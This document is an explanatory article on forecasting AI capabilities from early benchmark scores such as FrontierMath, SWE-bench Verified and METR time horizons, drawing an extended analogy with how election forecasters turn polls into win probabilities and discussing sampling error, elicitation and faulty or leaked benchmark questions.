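# Forecasting AI capability from early benchmark scores and the historical record

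## What an early benchmark score is used to predict

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers run an AI model on all the tasks and report one number, usually the percentage it got right. They can run the same tasks on other models to compare rivals, or to compare this year's models with last year's. If the best model solves 10% of a hard test today, people also use that score to predict how much of the test the best model will solve in a year, and what that model will be able to do outside the test.

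Election forecasters have a similar problem with polls. A five-point lead in June doesn't guarantee a win, but a forecaster can count how often candidates with that lead, that far from the vote, won earlier elections. Doing the same for AI means collecting past cases where researchers had an early score, looking up what followed, and using that record to estimate how likely a given outcome is.

### The benchmarks

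FrontierMath is a set of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the set has contained 338 problems since corrections in June 2026, with 295 in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4. For each problem, a model submits a short program that returns the answer, and it gets one point if the answer is correct and zero otherwise.

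SWE-bench Verified tests programming. As Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains, each of the benchmark's 500 tasks is based on a real issue raised with one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model gets the project's code and the description of the issue, and has to write a fix that passes automatic tests. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. The company has since stopped using the benchmark, and OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes the faults that remained.

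*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests hacking with 40 tasks from professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, where teams exploit a weakness in some software to retrieve a secret string. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team to solve it took, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Unaided, the models tested in 2024 solved no task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

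RE-Bench has seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research engineering, each meant to take a human expert about eight hours. They are among the tasks used to calculate the time horizon, a measure that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models.

A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent (a model plus the software that lets it use tools) on the same tasks several times over, and fits an S-shaped logistic curve. With $t$ for the human time and $p$ for the agent's chance of success, the curve is

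$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \log t)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ come out of the fit. The 50% horizon is the $t$ at which $p$ equals one half, which happens when $\log t = a/b$. This is a measure of how hard a task is, and has nothing to do with how long the agent spends on it. It also doesn't mean that every task of that length is a coin flip. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, that agent always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

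The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI estimates from 41 benchmarks together. Epoch AI estimates the models' capability and the benchmarks' difficulty jointly, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The ECI is an estimate of *latent capability*, an unobserved number that researchers assign to a model to explain its scores on many benchmarks at once. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scored every other model relative to those two.

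### The forecast as a conditional probability

A *reading* is a benchmark score from a given date, used as evidence about something later. The *outcome* is the later quantity or event being forecast, and the *lead time* is the time between the two.

A predicted outcome needs a date and a rule for deciding whether it happened, so that people who disagree about it can find out who was right. "AI will be good at programming soon" could be made precise as "On 1 July 2027, project maintainers will accept at least half of the fixes that the best public model writes for a named list of issues." The choice of rule can change the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, discusses forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that do most economically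 valuable work at or above human level. Forecasting platforms have to narrow that definition to something verifiable, which is easier to achieve, so their dates are probably earlier than those from surveys that use a broader definition.

Write $X$ for the reading, $L$ for the lead time and $Y$ for the outcome. What the forecaster wants is

$$P(Y \geq y \mid X = x,\ L)$$

that is, the chance that the outcome reaches some level $y$, given that the reading was $x$ and the wait is $L$.

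The simplest way to estimate the chance that a benchmark score will pass a given level within a year is to count how often similar scores did so in the past. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model once scored about 10% on each of 20 benchmarks, and that on 14 of them the best score passed 50% within a year. For a new benchmark with a reading of 10%, the estimated chance of passing 50% within a year is then 14/20, or 70%. Each of the 20 earlier readings, together with the outcome that followed it, is a *past case*.

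In practice, nobody has 20 past cases at exactly the right reading. Forecasters therefore use cases at other readings too, and fit a *mapping*, a rule that turns any reading into a distribution over outcomes. A line through the past cases gives only a single number for next year's score, but the probability that the score will pass 50% also depends on how far the past cases fell from the line.

These predictions work only if the new score is comparable with the old ones. One common reason scores aren't comparable is a difference in *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its SWE-bench Verified software in February 2026, so an increase between a January score and a March score could come from a better model, better software or both.

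The other is *saturation*, when top scores are so close to a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates models. METR, for instance, has warned since May 2026 that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Benchmarks also fail to separate models at the bottom of the scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT and GPT-2 would both get 0% on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 was substantially more capable. A score of zero doesn't show whether a model is just short of its first success or far from it.

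### Three kinds of outcome

The easiest outcome to forecast is a later score on the same benchmark, because the tasks and marking stay the same. The main unknown is how fast models improve, which is still hard to predict. When FrontierMath came out, Epoch AI reported that models solved less than 2% of it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), by a mathematician who later wrote problems for Tier 4, describes a feeling at the launch that scores would not exceed 5%. Within months they were 10 to 25%.

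A later result on a different measure is harder to predict, because models that do well on one test don't always do equally well on another. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73, and it fell to 0.68 for benchmarks from different subject categories. The rankings agree a lot, but not nearly enough to treat the tests as interchangeable.

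One such mapping is from a general capability score to a time horizon. Ho and colleagues, who built the statistical method behind the ECI, used models that had both a capability score and a horizon published by METR. They fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of these models and kept the other 40% as a check. The R² was 0.85, meaning that capability accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

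The lead time in that exercise is zero, though, because both numbers belong to the same model. Forecasting next year's time horizon requires first forecasting next year's capability score and then converting it, and each step introduces error.

Performance on real work is harder still to predict. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested the gap between benchmark scores and real work on SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the programmers who look after the projects being fixed, reviewed proposed fixes (pull requests, or PRs) that the automatic grader had marked as correct. They said they would not accept many of them into the main code.

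Outcomes like this are also expensive to observe, so records of them will always be scarcer than benchmark scores. METR had to recruit the maintainers by cold email and pay them by the hour, and its study still covered only 3 of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 issues.

The measured length of a task also depends on who does it. METR's tasks are self-contained, while an employee draws on years of familiarity with the job. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, so a task that takes a contractor two hours could take a maintainer ten minutes.

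Lead times are also longer when the predicted outcome is an economic effect rather than a test result. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between the dates when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it affects outcomes such as productivity. In American manufacturing, the sector-wide gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads much faster than electric motors (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so forecasters should not apply that lag to AI. But they do need to specify which of the three dates they are predicting.

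### Checking a forecast

A *backtest* fits a forecasting method to data up to some past date and scores its forecasts against what came after. Hiding the later data matters because almost any curve looks impressive on the points used to fit it.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested forecasting methods on 19 open-source models and 12 collections of dated test questions. Each method predicted the next yearly or monthly score using only earlier scores. Repeating the latest score gave a smaller typical error than averaging all past scores, by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones. This kind of crude rule is a useful baseline, because a more complex mapping is only worth using if it predicts better. However, the study followed unchanged models on newer questions. Forecasting AI progress involves new models, for which the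 latest score may be a much worse guide.

A *prediction interval* is a range meant to contain a future outcome with a stated probability. It is easy to confuse with a confidence interval for a trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain an average of 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67 for that average. Individual models land above and below the trend, so a 95% prediction interval for the next leading model has to be wider.

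*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about 70 of them should happen. One forecast isn't enough to tell whether someone is calibrated, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

For a single yes-or-no forecast the usual mark is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and 1 if the event happens, or 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

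- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Forecasters then average the score over many questions. Someone with no information can get exactly 0.25 by answering 50% to everything, so a method that averages above 0.25 over a long run of questions has done worse than uninformed answers would.

The error is squared so that forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, the expected score is $q(p-1)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest, and therefore best, when $p = q$.

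The Brier score also depends on how well a forecaster distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration doesn't measure. If 60% of the events in a set of questions happen, a forecaster who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't distinguished between them at all. The forecaster's average Brier score is 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

### Who uses these forecasts, and what the alternatives are

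AI developers need warning before a model becomes dangerous, because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the benchmark as part of the Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for managing severe risks. Under this framework, OpenAI develops metrics to "track, evaluate, and forecast" how well models can act on their own. Governments have a similar interest. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to decide in advance what would make them revise their plans, and they suggest as one trigger an AI system that completes multiweek software projects by itself.

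People who forecast AI timelines use the scores most directly. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued, the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. They also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, which would make the date earlier.

The most common alternative is to ask experts. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. A year earlier, the median was 2060. In the same survey, researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, which is odd because the two questions are so similar. Experts may well know things that no benchmark captures, but their opinions don't come with a mapping that others could rerun on old data, and nobody has a track record at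 predicting AGI.

Another option is to extrapolate computing power. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimated when enough computing power would be available to match reference points such as the human brain, and arrived at a median of around 2050 for transformative AI. Computing power is useful for forecasting because it can be measured in physical units and has grown fairly regularly. But Sarma and colleagues note that such models assume, rather than demonstrate, that brain-equivalent computing leads to AGI. Some researchers instead use computing power as one input to a benchmark forecast, so they can check past scores to see what performance a given amount of computing produced.

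## How election forecasters turn polls into probabilities

An election forecaster turns polls into a probability, such as a 79% chance that the Democrat wins. The forecaster averages the polls, corrects for pollsters who habitually lean towards one side, shrinks the lead, looks up how far similar forecasts missed in the past, and then does a simple calculation. The hard part is estimating the likely miss, because polls are off by more than their stated margins of error, and often in the same direction.

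### From polls to an expected margin

If a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen respondents support a candidate, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. *Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, takes as its example a Tennessee poll from October 2012 with 609 respondents. For a sample of that size the formula gives about ±4 points. Ten such polls pooled together would have a margin of about ±1.3, which is why forecasters average.

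*The "Timeline" Method of Studying Electoral Dynamics* (Wlezien, Jennings and Erikson, 2017) uses data from 45 countries in which about nine days in ten had no poll. Someone studying old elections can fill a gap by drawing a line between the polls on either side. A forecaster doesn't have the later poll yet and has to carry the last one forward. Anyone who backtests a method on the filled-in data is therefore using polls that hadn't been taken at the time of the forecast.

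Pollsters also differ in whom they reach and how they weight the answers, so some regularly report better numbers for one party. This is called a house effect. *Evidence of Systematic Bias in 2008 Presidential Polling (preliminary report)* (2008) compared pairs of pollsters on days when both reported. If one firm has the Democrat 3 points higher than another on the same days, a change in public opinion can't explain the gap, but either firm could be the one that leans. Past election results help to identify which one does, and *Bayesian forecasting of electoral outcomes with new parties' competition* (2016) estimates each pollster's lasting lean from its errors across several elections.

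The corrected average describes how people would vote today. By election day, large leads have usually shrunk. To find out by how much, Wlezien and colleagues fit a line across past elections:

$$V = a + bP + \varepsilon$$

Here $P$ is the lead in the polls, $V$ is the final margin and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The line is fitted separately for each number of days before the election, first with polls from 200 days before each election, then with polls from 199 days before, and so on. If $a$ is zero and the slope $b$ is 0.8, a forecaster should expect a 10-point lead in the polls to become a final margin of 8 points.

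The same line can be written as $F + b(P - F)$, where $F$ is the margin the forecaster would expect without polls. Political scientists estimate $F$ from the "fundamentals". In the United States, the president's party tends to do better when the economy is growing and the president is popular, and worse when it is seeking a third consecutive term. Wlezien argues in his slides *The Timeline of Presidential Elections* that campaigns mostly "deliver" these fundamentals, as voters drift back to their usual party and to their judgement of the president. An unusually big early lead is therefore more likely to shrink than to grow.

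In an invented example, a candidate leads by 7 points in June polls, the forecast from fundamentals is a 1-point win, and the slope for June polls is 0.5. The expected margin is 1 + 0.5 × (7 − 1) = 4 points.

Converting polls into forecasts makes a real difference to their accuracy. In the Iowa Electronic Markets, traders buy shares that pay out according to a candidate's share of the vote, and the prices come closer to the result than raw poll margins from the same day. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, point out that prices are already forecasts, unlike polls. After they converted the polls using the past relationship between polls and the vote, the polls beat the prices more often than not, although many people had taken the raw comparison as proof that markets beat polls.

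A good forecast shouldn't drift in a predictable direction. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, give the example of 1988, when a well-informed political scientist in July could have expected the polls to move towards George H. W. Bush. A reasonable forecast at that point should already have included that expected shift.

### From the margin to a probability

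The expected margin will be wrong by some amount. If past errors at the same lead time follow a bell-shaped normal distribution around zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$, then a candidate with an expected margin of $m$ wins with probability

$$P(\text{win}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. For the candidate with an expected margin of 4 points:

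- with a standard deviation of 5 points, $\Phi(4/5) = \Phi(0.8)$, or 79%
- with a standard deviation of 10 points, $\Phi(4/10) = \Phi(0.4)$, or 66%

The lead is the same both times. The 13-point difference comes entirely from how far off the forecaster expects it to be.

Those two standard deviations are about right for real polls. *Election Polling Errors across Time and Space* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2018) compares each party's poll share with its share of the vote, using 30,916 national polls from 351 elections in 45 countries. To convert the paper's average absolute errors roughly for use in the formula, we can multiply them by about 1.25, which gives the standard deviation for a normal distribution. We then double the result to get the error on the margin, because in a two-party race each point one candidate gains is a point the other loses.

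| Time before the vote | Average error in a party's share | Approximate SD of the margin | Chance of winning with an expected margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 to 200 days | about 4 points | 10 points | 66% |
| 50 days | about 3 points | 7.5 points | 70% |
| Eve of the election | just under 2 points | 5 points | 79% |

The last two columns are approximate because the errors are for unadjusted polls and many of the elections had more than two serious parties. A forecaster who shrinks the lead properly should do somewhat better.

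A candidate's estimated chance of winning is very sensitive to small changes in the expected vote share and its standard deviation. For the 2020 American election, Gelman and colleagues assume that Joe Biden needed 51.7% of the two-party vote to win, because the electoral college favoured his opponent. With an expected share of 54% and a standard deviation of 2 points, his chance of winning was $\Phi(2.3/2)$, or 87.5%. Lowering the expected share by half a point reduces that to 81.6%, while raising the standard deviation from 2 to 3 points instead reduces it by about ten percentage points. The decimal in 87.5% is meaningless because nobody can measure public opinion to within half a point.

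Readers also confuse the probability of winning with the vote share. They may see a 60% chance and expect the landslide that 60% of the vote would be, when the race is close to a tie.

### How far polls miss

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on the accuracy of American polls. It compares 4,221 polls with the results of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of the campaign, so voters had little time to change their minds.

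The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what most of the stated margins implied. It varied by office:

| Office | Typical error | Error expected from random sampling alone | How often the 95% interval contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 73% |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 74% |
| President | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 88% |

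A poll's 95% interval should miss the result one time in twenty, but in races for senator and governor it missed more than one time in four. The margin of error covers only the random error from sampling respondents. It leaves out errors that arise when the pollster can't reach some people, when others refuse to answer, and when the pollster guesses wrong about who will vote. Voters who change their minds late don't seem to explain much of the gap. In a second set of 7,040 polls from the last 100 days of campaigns, the typical error was about the same a week before the vote as a month before.

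Jennings and Wlezien found a similar gap internationally. In the 16 countries where they knew the sample sizes, random sampling should have produced an average error of 0.7 points, but the actual average was 1.8.

They also found that the errors have been stable, even though pollsters moved from door-to-door interviews to telephone and then internet polls, and far fewer people now agree to answer. The average error in the final week of the campaign was 2.1 points in the 1940s and 1950s, 2.1 in the 1960s and 1970s, and 2.0 since 2000. Forecasters can therefore still use a miss from 1970 as evidence about how big the next one might be.

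The accuracy of polls depends heavily on lead time. For *The Timeline of Presidential Elections* (2012), Erikson and Wlezien gathered close to 2,000 national polls covering every American presidential election from 1952 to 2008. The political scientist John Sides describes how they used each day's polls to predict the results of the 13 elections with polls going back 300 days. At 300 days, the R² was close to zero. It rose sharply over the next three months or so, as voters got to know the likely nominees, and even more sharply in the last three months. By the final week, the correlation between polls and results was 0.91 across the 19 elections from 1936 to 2008.

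Early polls predict results much better in some other studies. Jennings and Wlezien (2015), in *Political Parties and the Timeline of Elections*, report that polls taken years before the vote already contain substantial information about the result, partly because voters settle on a party earlier in legislative elections than in presidential ones. But parties also differ a lot in size, and Wlezien and colleagues calculate that lasting differences between parties and countries account for 86% of the variation in poll support. A poll that puts a major party 30 points above a fringe party will probably still have them in the right order three years later, but that doesn't help predict which of two major parties will win.

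### Errors that polls share

The polls in a given race tend to miss in the same direction, and averaging them does not reduce the error they share. If their errors were independent, the average of ten polls with a typical error of 3.5 points would typically be off by only 1.1 points.

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used a statistical model to separate polling error into a bias shared by all of an election's polls and additional scatter in individual polls. The average size of the shared bias was 2.1 percentage points in Senate races, 2.3 in governors' races and 1.2 in presidential races. To check whether extra noise alone could explain the errors, they simulated unbiased polls with twice the normal variance. The averages of those simulated polls were still much closer to the election results than the real averages were.

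With $s$ for the standard deviation of the shared error and $u$ for that of each poll's own error, the average of $n$ polls has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{s^2 + \frac{u^2}{n}}$$

A shared bias that averages about 2 points in size corresponds to an $s$ of about 2.5. Since single polls are off by 3.5 overall, that leaves about 2.4 for $u$. Averaging ten polls then reduces the error from 3.5 points to 2.6, and averaging a hundred reduces it only to 2.5.

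Pollsters share errors because they all have trouble reaching the same kinds of people and use similar questions to guess who will vote, so a surprise in turnout biases all their polls in the same direction. Errors are also correlated across races. When polls in a state overestimated the Republican for president, they tended to overestimate the Republican for senator too, with a correlation of 0.50. British polls also share errors. *A Moving Target?* analyses 794 polls from Britain's 21 post-war general elections and finds that a substantial part of the variation in error is between elections.

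Forecasters can make $\sigma$ large enough to allow for the shared error, but they can't correct for it in advance as they do for a house effect. Across all the elections in the American data, the errors were centred near zero, so the next error could be in either direction.

Whether states share polling errors matters most when an election depends on several of them. Suppose a candidate needs to win only one of three states and has an 80% chance in each. If the polling errors are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If all three states have the same error, the chance is 20%.

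In 2016, Hillary Clinton led Donald Trump in the polls, and the New York Times put her chance of winning at 85% the day before the vote. The Princeton Election Consortium, an academic forecasting project, put it at 99%, according to Fortune (2020). Trump beat the forecasts by about 2 points nationally and won nearly all the key swing states. A 2-point national miss is ordinary by the standards of the past 70 years, but errors in the state polls reached historical highs. Gelman and colleagues say this was partly because pollsters in some Midwestern states interviewed too many highly educated voters and didn't adjust for it. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) attributes a sizeable part of the increase in bias to the large number of undecided voters.

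One upset can't show that the 85% forecast was wrong, since events with a 15% chance do happen. The 99% forecast is much harder to defend, because an ordinary polling error shared between states was enough to cause the upset.

By 2020, many pollsters had fixed the education problem. Fortune warned a few days before the vote that they were "fighting the last war" and might be making new mistakes. The polls did miss again, and Tierney and Volfovsky (2022), in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling*, call 2016 and 2020 "historic misses". The favourite still won this time, so forecasters who check only whether they called the winner would learn nothing from the miss, even though it was the kind of error they need to allow for.

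Gelman and one of his co-authors, G. Elliott Morris, had worked on The Economist's forecast for 2020, and an early version gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. They thought this was too high, looked for the cause, and found some bugs. Fixing the bugs and increasing the correlations between states lowered the figure only to 98%.

Gelman and colleagues suspected that FiveThirtyEight, a rival forecasting site, had also set its correlations between states too low. Its forecast gave a 95% interval of 42% to 60% for Biden's vote share in Florida, where the polls had him at 52%. Their explanation is that a model with correlations that are too low needs unrealistically wide ranges for single states to produce a sensible range for the country. The forecast also implied that if Trump won California, he would still have a 30% chance of losing the election, even though a Republican who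 won such a heavily Democratic state would almost certainly be winning nearly everywhere.

*No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) reports that the 2024 polls were off by about 2 points, and this time the forecasters had allowed for an error of that size. Their probabilities were close to 50-50 because the expected margin was near zero. The formula then gives about 50% however large $\sigma$ is, so some readers were wrong to take the probabilities as a prediction of a very close result.

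### Checking the probabilities

In *How Good Are FiveThirtyEight Forecasts?* (2023), FiveThirtyEight tested its own forecasts for calibration and compared them with an unskilled estimate that used only historical averages. A 2019 version of its calibration chart, by Boice and Wezerek, drew on hundreds of thousands of predictions.

Gelman and colleagues argue that the number of predictions makes this evidence look much stronger than it is. The total includes a separate prediction for every race on every day the site had a forecast. But a Senate race with 100 daily forecasts has only one result, and races in the same year share their polling errors. All those predictions came from only a few election years, so the chart could reveal severe overconfidence but not mild overconfidence. Gelman and Morris had worked on a competing forecast, so they weren't neutral judges, but the argument applies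 equally to their own model.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood warn that the relationship between polls and results can change over time, so a model fitted to past elections may fail in a new one even if it has a good record. Presidential elections are too rare for anyone to notice such a change quickly.

### The same calculation for a benchmark

The final calculation works for a benchmark if the forecaster replaces the normal distribution with one that stops at 100%, the highest possible score. With a normal distribution, a forecaster who expected a score of 73%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would be forecasting a 9% chance of a score above 100%.

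The usual solution is to work with the logit of the score,

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which has no upper or lower limit. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 73% has a logit of about 1.0, and 80% has a logit of about 1.39. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues use the same scale for the bias in their polling model.

Suppose the forecast for next year's best score is 73%, and past forecasts with the same lead time have missed by a standard deviation of 0.8 on the logit scale. (The 0.8 is invented for the example.) The chance that the score reaches 80% is

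$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.39 - 1.0}{0.8}\right) = 1 - \Phi(0.48) \approx 31\%$$

The same assumptions give a wide 90% prediction interval around the 73% forecast, from about 42% to 91%.

As with the polls, the probability depends heavily on the size of the error. If the standard deviation were 0.4, the chance of reaching 80% would be 17%, and if it were 1.6, the chance would be 40%. A larger error moves the probability towards 50%, which raises it here but lowered it for the candidate with a 4-point lead.

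Gelman and colleagues give a good reason to forecast a benchmark score first and then convert it into a probability of passing 80%, rather than predict directly whether it will pass. In elections, landslides are so easy to call that a correct call is almost no evidence that a method works, and near-ties are little better than coin flips. A forecast of the vote share can be tested against the full result every time. Likewise, a benchmark score that rose from 10% to 79% and one that stayed at 10% both fall short of 80%, but they are very different evidence about how fast scores rise.

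Benchmark forecasts can share errors, just as election polls can. If AI progress speeds up, next year's scores will probably beat the forecasts on many benchmarks at once. Forecasting five benchmarks therefore gives someone far fewer than five independent chances to be right.

### Where the likeness fails

Shrinking the lead is the step that transfers worst to AI benchmarks. Poll leads tend to fall back towards a long-run level that forecasters can estimate from the economy and past votes. The best score on a benchmark has no such level, and it normally rises until it nears the ceiling. An AI forecaster has to estimate growth instead, and an error in the growth rate causes larger errors in longer-range forecasts.

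Elections also have a fixed date, known months ahead, so a forecaster can compare the polls from 100 days before the vote across 15 past campaigns. A benchmark forecaster has to choose the date, and the benchmark may no longer be usable by then. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath about two years after its release, and OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified.

Forecasters can combine errors from different decades into one $\sigma$ because one percent of the vote meant the same thing in 1952 as in 2012, and the winning line in a two-candidate popular vote is always 50%. But ten points on one benchmark may be a much bigger step than ten points on another, and a threshold such as 80% is an arbitrary choice. Using the logit keeps scores below 100%, but it doesn't make the questions on two tests equally hard.

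The most serious difference between polls and benchmarks is how directly they measure the outcome being forecast. Pollsters ask people how they would vote, so the remaining error just before the election is small, and the official count shows exactly how large it was. A benchmark score is that close to its outcome only when the outcome is a later score on the same test. If the forecast is about whether AI can do a programmer's job, the benchmark tasks are a substitute for the job, and a forecast based on a score from the day before could still be far off.

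## How far an early score can be trusted

Any error in a benchmark score carries into a forecast based on it. Pollsters publish a margin of error, although it covers only about half of the actual error in polls, while AI developers mostly publish a percentage alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes a habit of printing the highest score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead.

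A forecaster can calculate how much error chance might add to an early score. The usual formula for this leaves out the testers' setup, faults in the questions and the choice of which scores to publish, all of which can cause bigger errors.

### Chance

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, as for a poll:

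- 500 tasks at a score of 80%: 1.8 points
- 40 tasks at a score of 50%: 7.9 points

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Cybench has only 40, so a score of 50% on Cybench has a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 65%.

The formula is unreliable at the very low scores where new benchmarks tend to start. If a model solves none of 40 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a model that would solve 7% of such tasks in the long run has about a 5% chance of failing all 40. Low scores are also noisier on the logit scale, where the standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. For 40 tasks, that is 0.32 at a score of 50% and 0.73 at a score of 5%.

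Questions often aren't independent either. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong, so these questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones would. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when he ignored the grouping and 1.34 when he allowed for it. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, allowing for the grouping increased the standard error by just 10%.

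When questions come in groups of $m$ and scores within each group have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 projects, an average of about 42 per project. A hypothetical correlation of only 0.05 would raise the standard error from 1.8 points to 3.1.

A model can also answer the same question differently on different runs. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing benchmark results, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two rival models. Averaging several runs makes the score more precise, but only up to a point. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions. Averaging four runs per question halves the variance of the score, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds. With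 40 questions, four runs reduce the standard error from 7.9 points to 5.6, and more runs can't bring it below 4.6.

Those last 4.6 points come from the choice of tasks, and they matter if the score is supposed to represent hacking in general. If the forecast is about a later score on the same 40 tasks, that choice is fixed, and the main concern is variation between runs.

Comparing two models on the same questions also removes some of the error, because both models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose both score about 80% on 500 questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gap between them has a standard error of 2.5 points. If their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, comparing them question by question reduces that to 1.8 points.

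### The testers' setup

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified with deliberately simple software. The model could run commands and Python code and edit files, with at most 50 messages per task. It scored about 33%, while the best public setup using the same model scored 62.2%.

That 29-point gap is about 14 times the standard error of a 33% score on 500 tasks. The better setups typically let the model use more computing power, and some were designed around the benchmark, with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Pimpale and colleagues found a much smaller gap on Cybench, probably because far fewer people had tried to improve scores there.

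Poor elicitation makes a score too low, so an early score from a simple setup is closer to a lower bound on the model's capability than to an estimate of it.

Testing every model with the same simple setup keeps the scores comparable but understates what the best models can do. The best public score for each model is closer to the real frontier, but almost every one comes from a different setup. Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for the two cases, which is better than mixing the two kinds of score and hoping the differences cancel out.

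### Faulty and leaked questions

OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 82 of those (59.4%) had tests that reject correct fixes. The audit also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that were more likely to be faulty. But the 82 faulty tasks are still 16% of the total. A model that wrote a correct fix every time, but never the particular fix those tests accept, would score at most about 84%. Leaked solutions can raise scores, since a model that remembers the original fix can pass even an unfair test, but the two errors don't necessarily cancel.

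Faulty tests probably affect late scores more than early ones, because a weak model would have failed many of the hard tasks anyway. Stronger models lose points they should have won, so progress appears to level off too soon.

FrontierMath had even more faults. Epoch AI gives error rates of 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 of the original version and 40% for Tier 4. When Epoch uses old scores in the ECI, it rescales them so that the highest possible score counts as 100%. A score of 30% on the old Tiers 1 to 3 becomes 30/57, or about 53%. Someone reading the original score would have thought the model could gain 70 more points, when it could gain only 27. The correction is approximate because it assumes models got no credit on the faulty problems.

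MMLU, an older benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to law. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

Leaks are harder to measure than faulty questions. METR (2026) looked for signs of them by recalculating its time horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. For most models, the 50% horizon moved by no more than 5 to 10%. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

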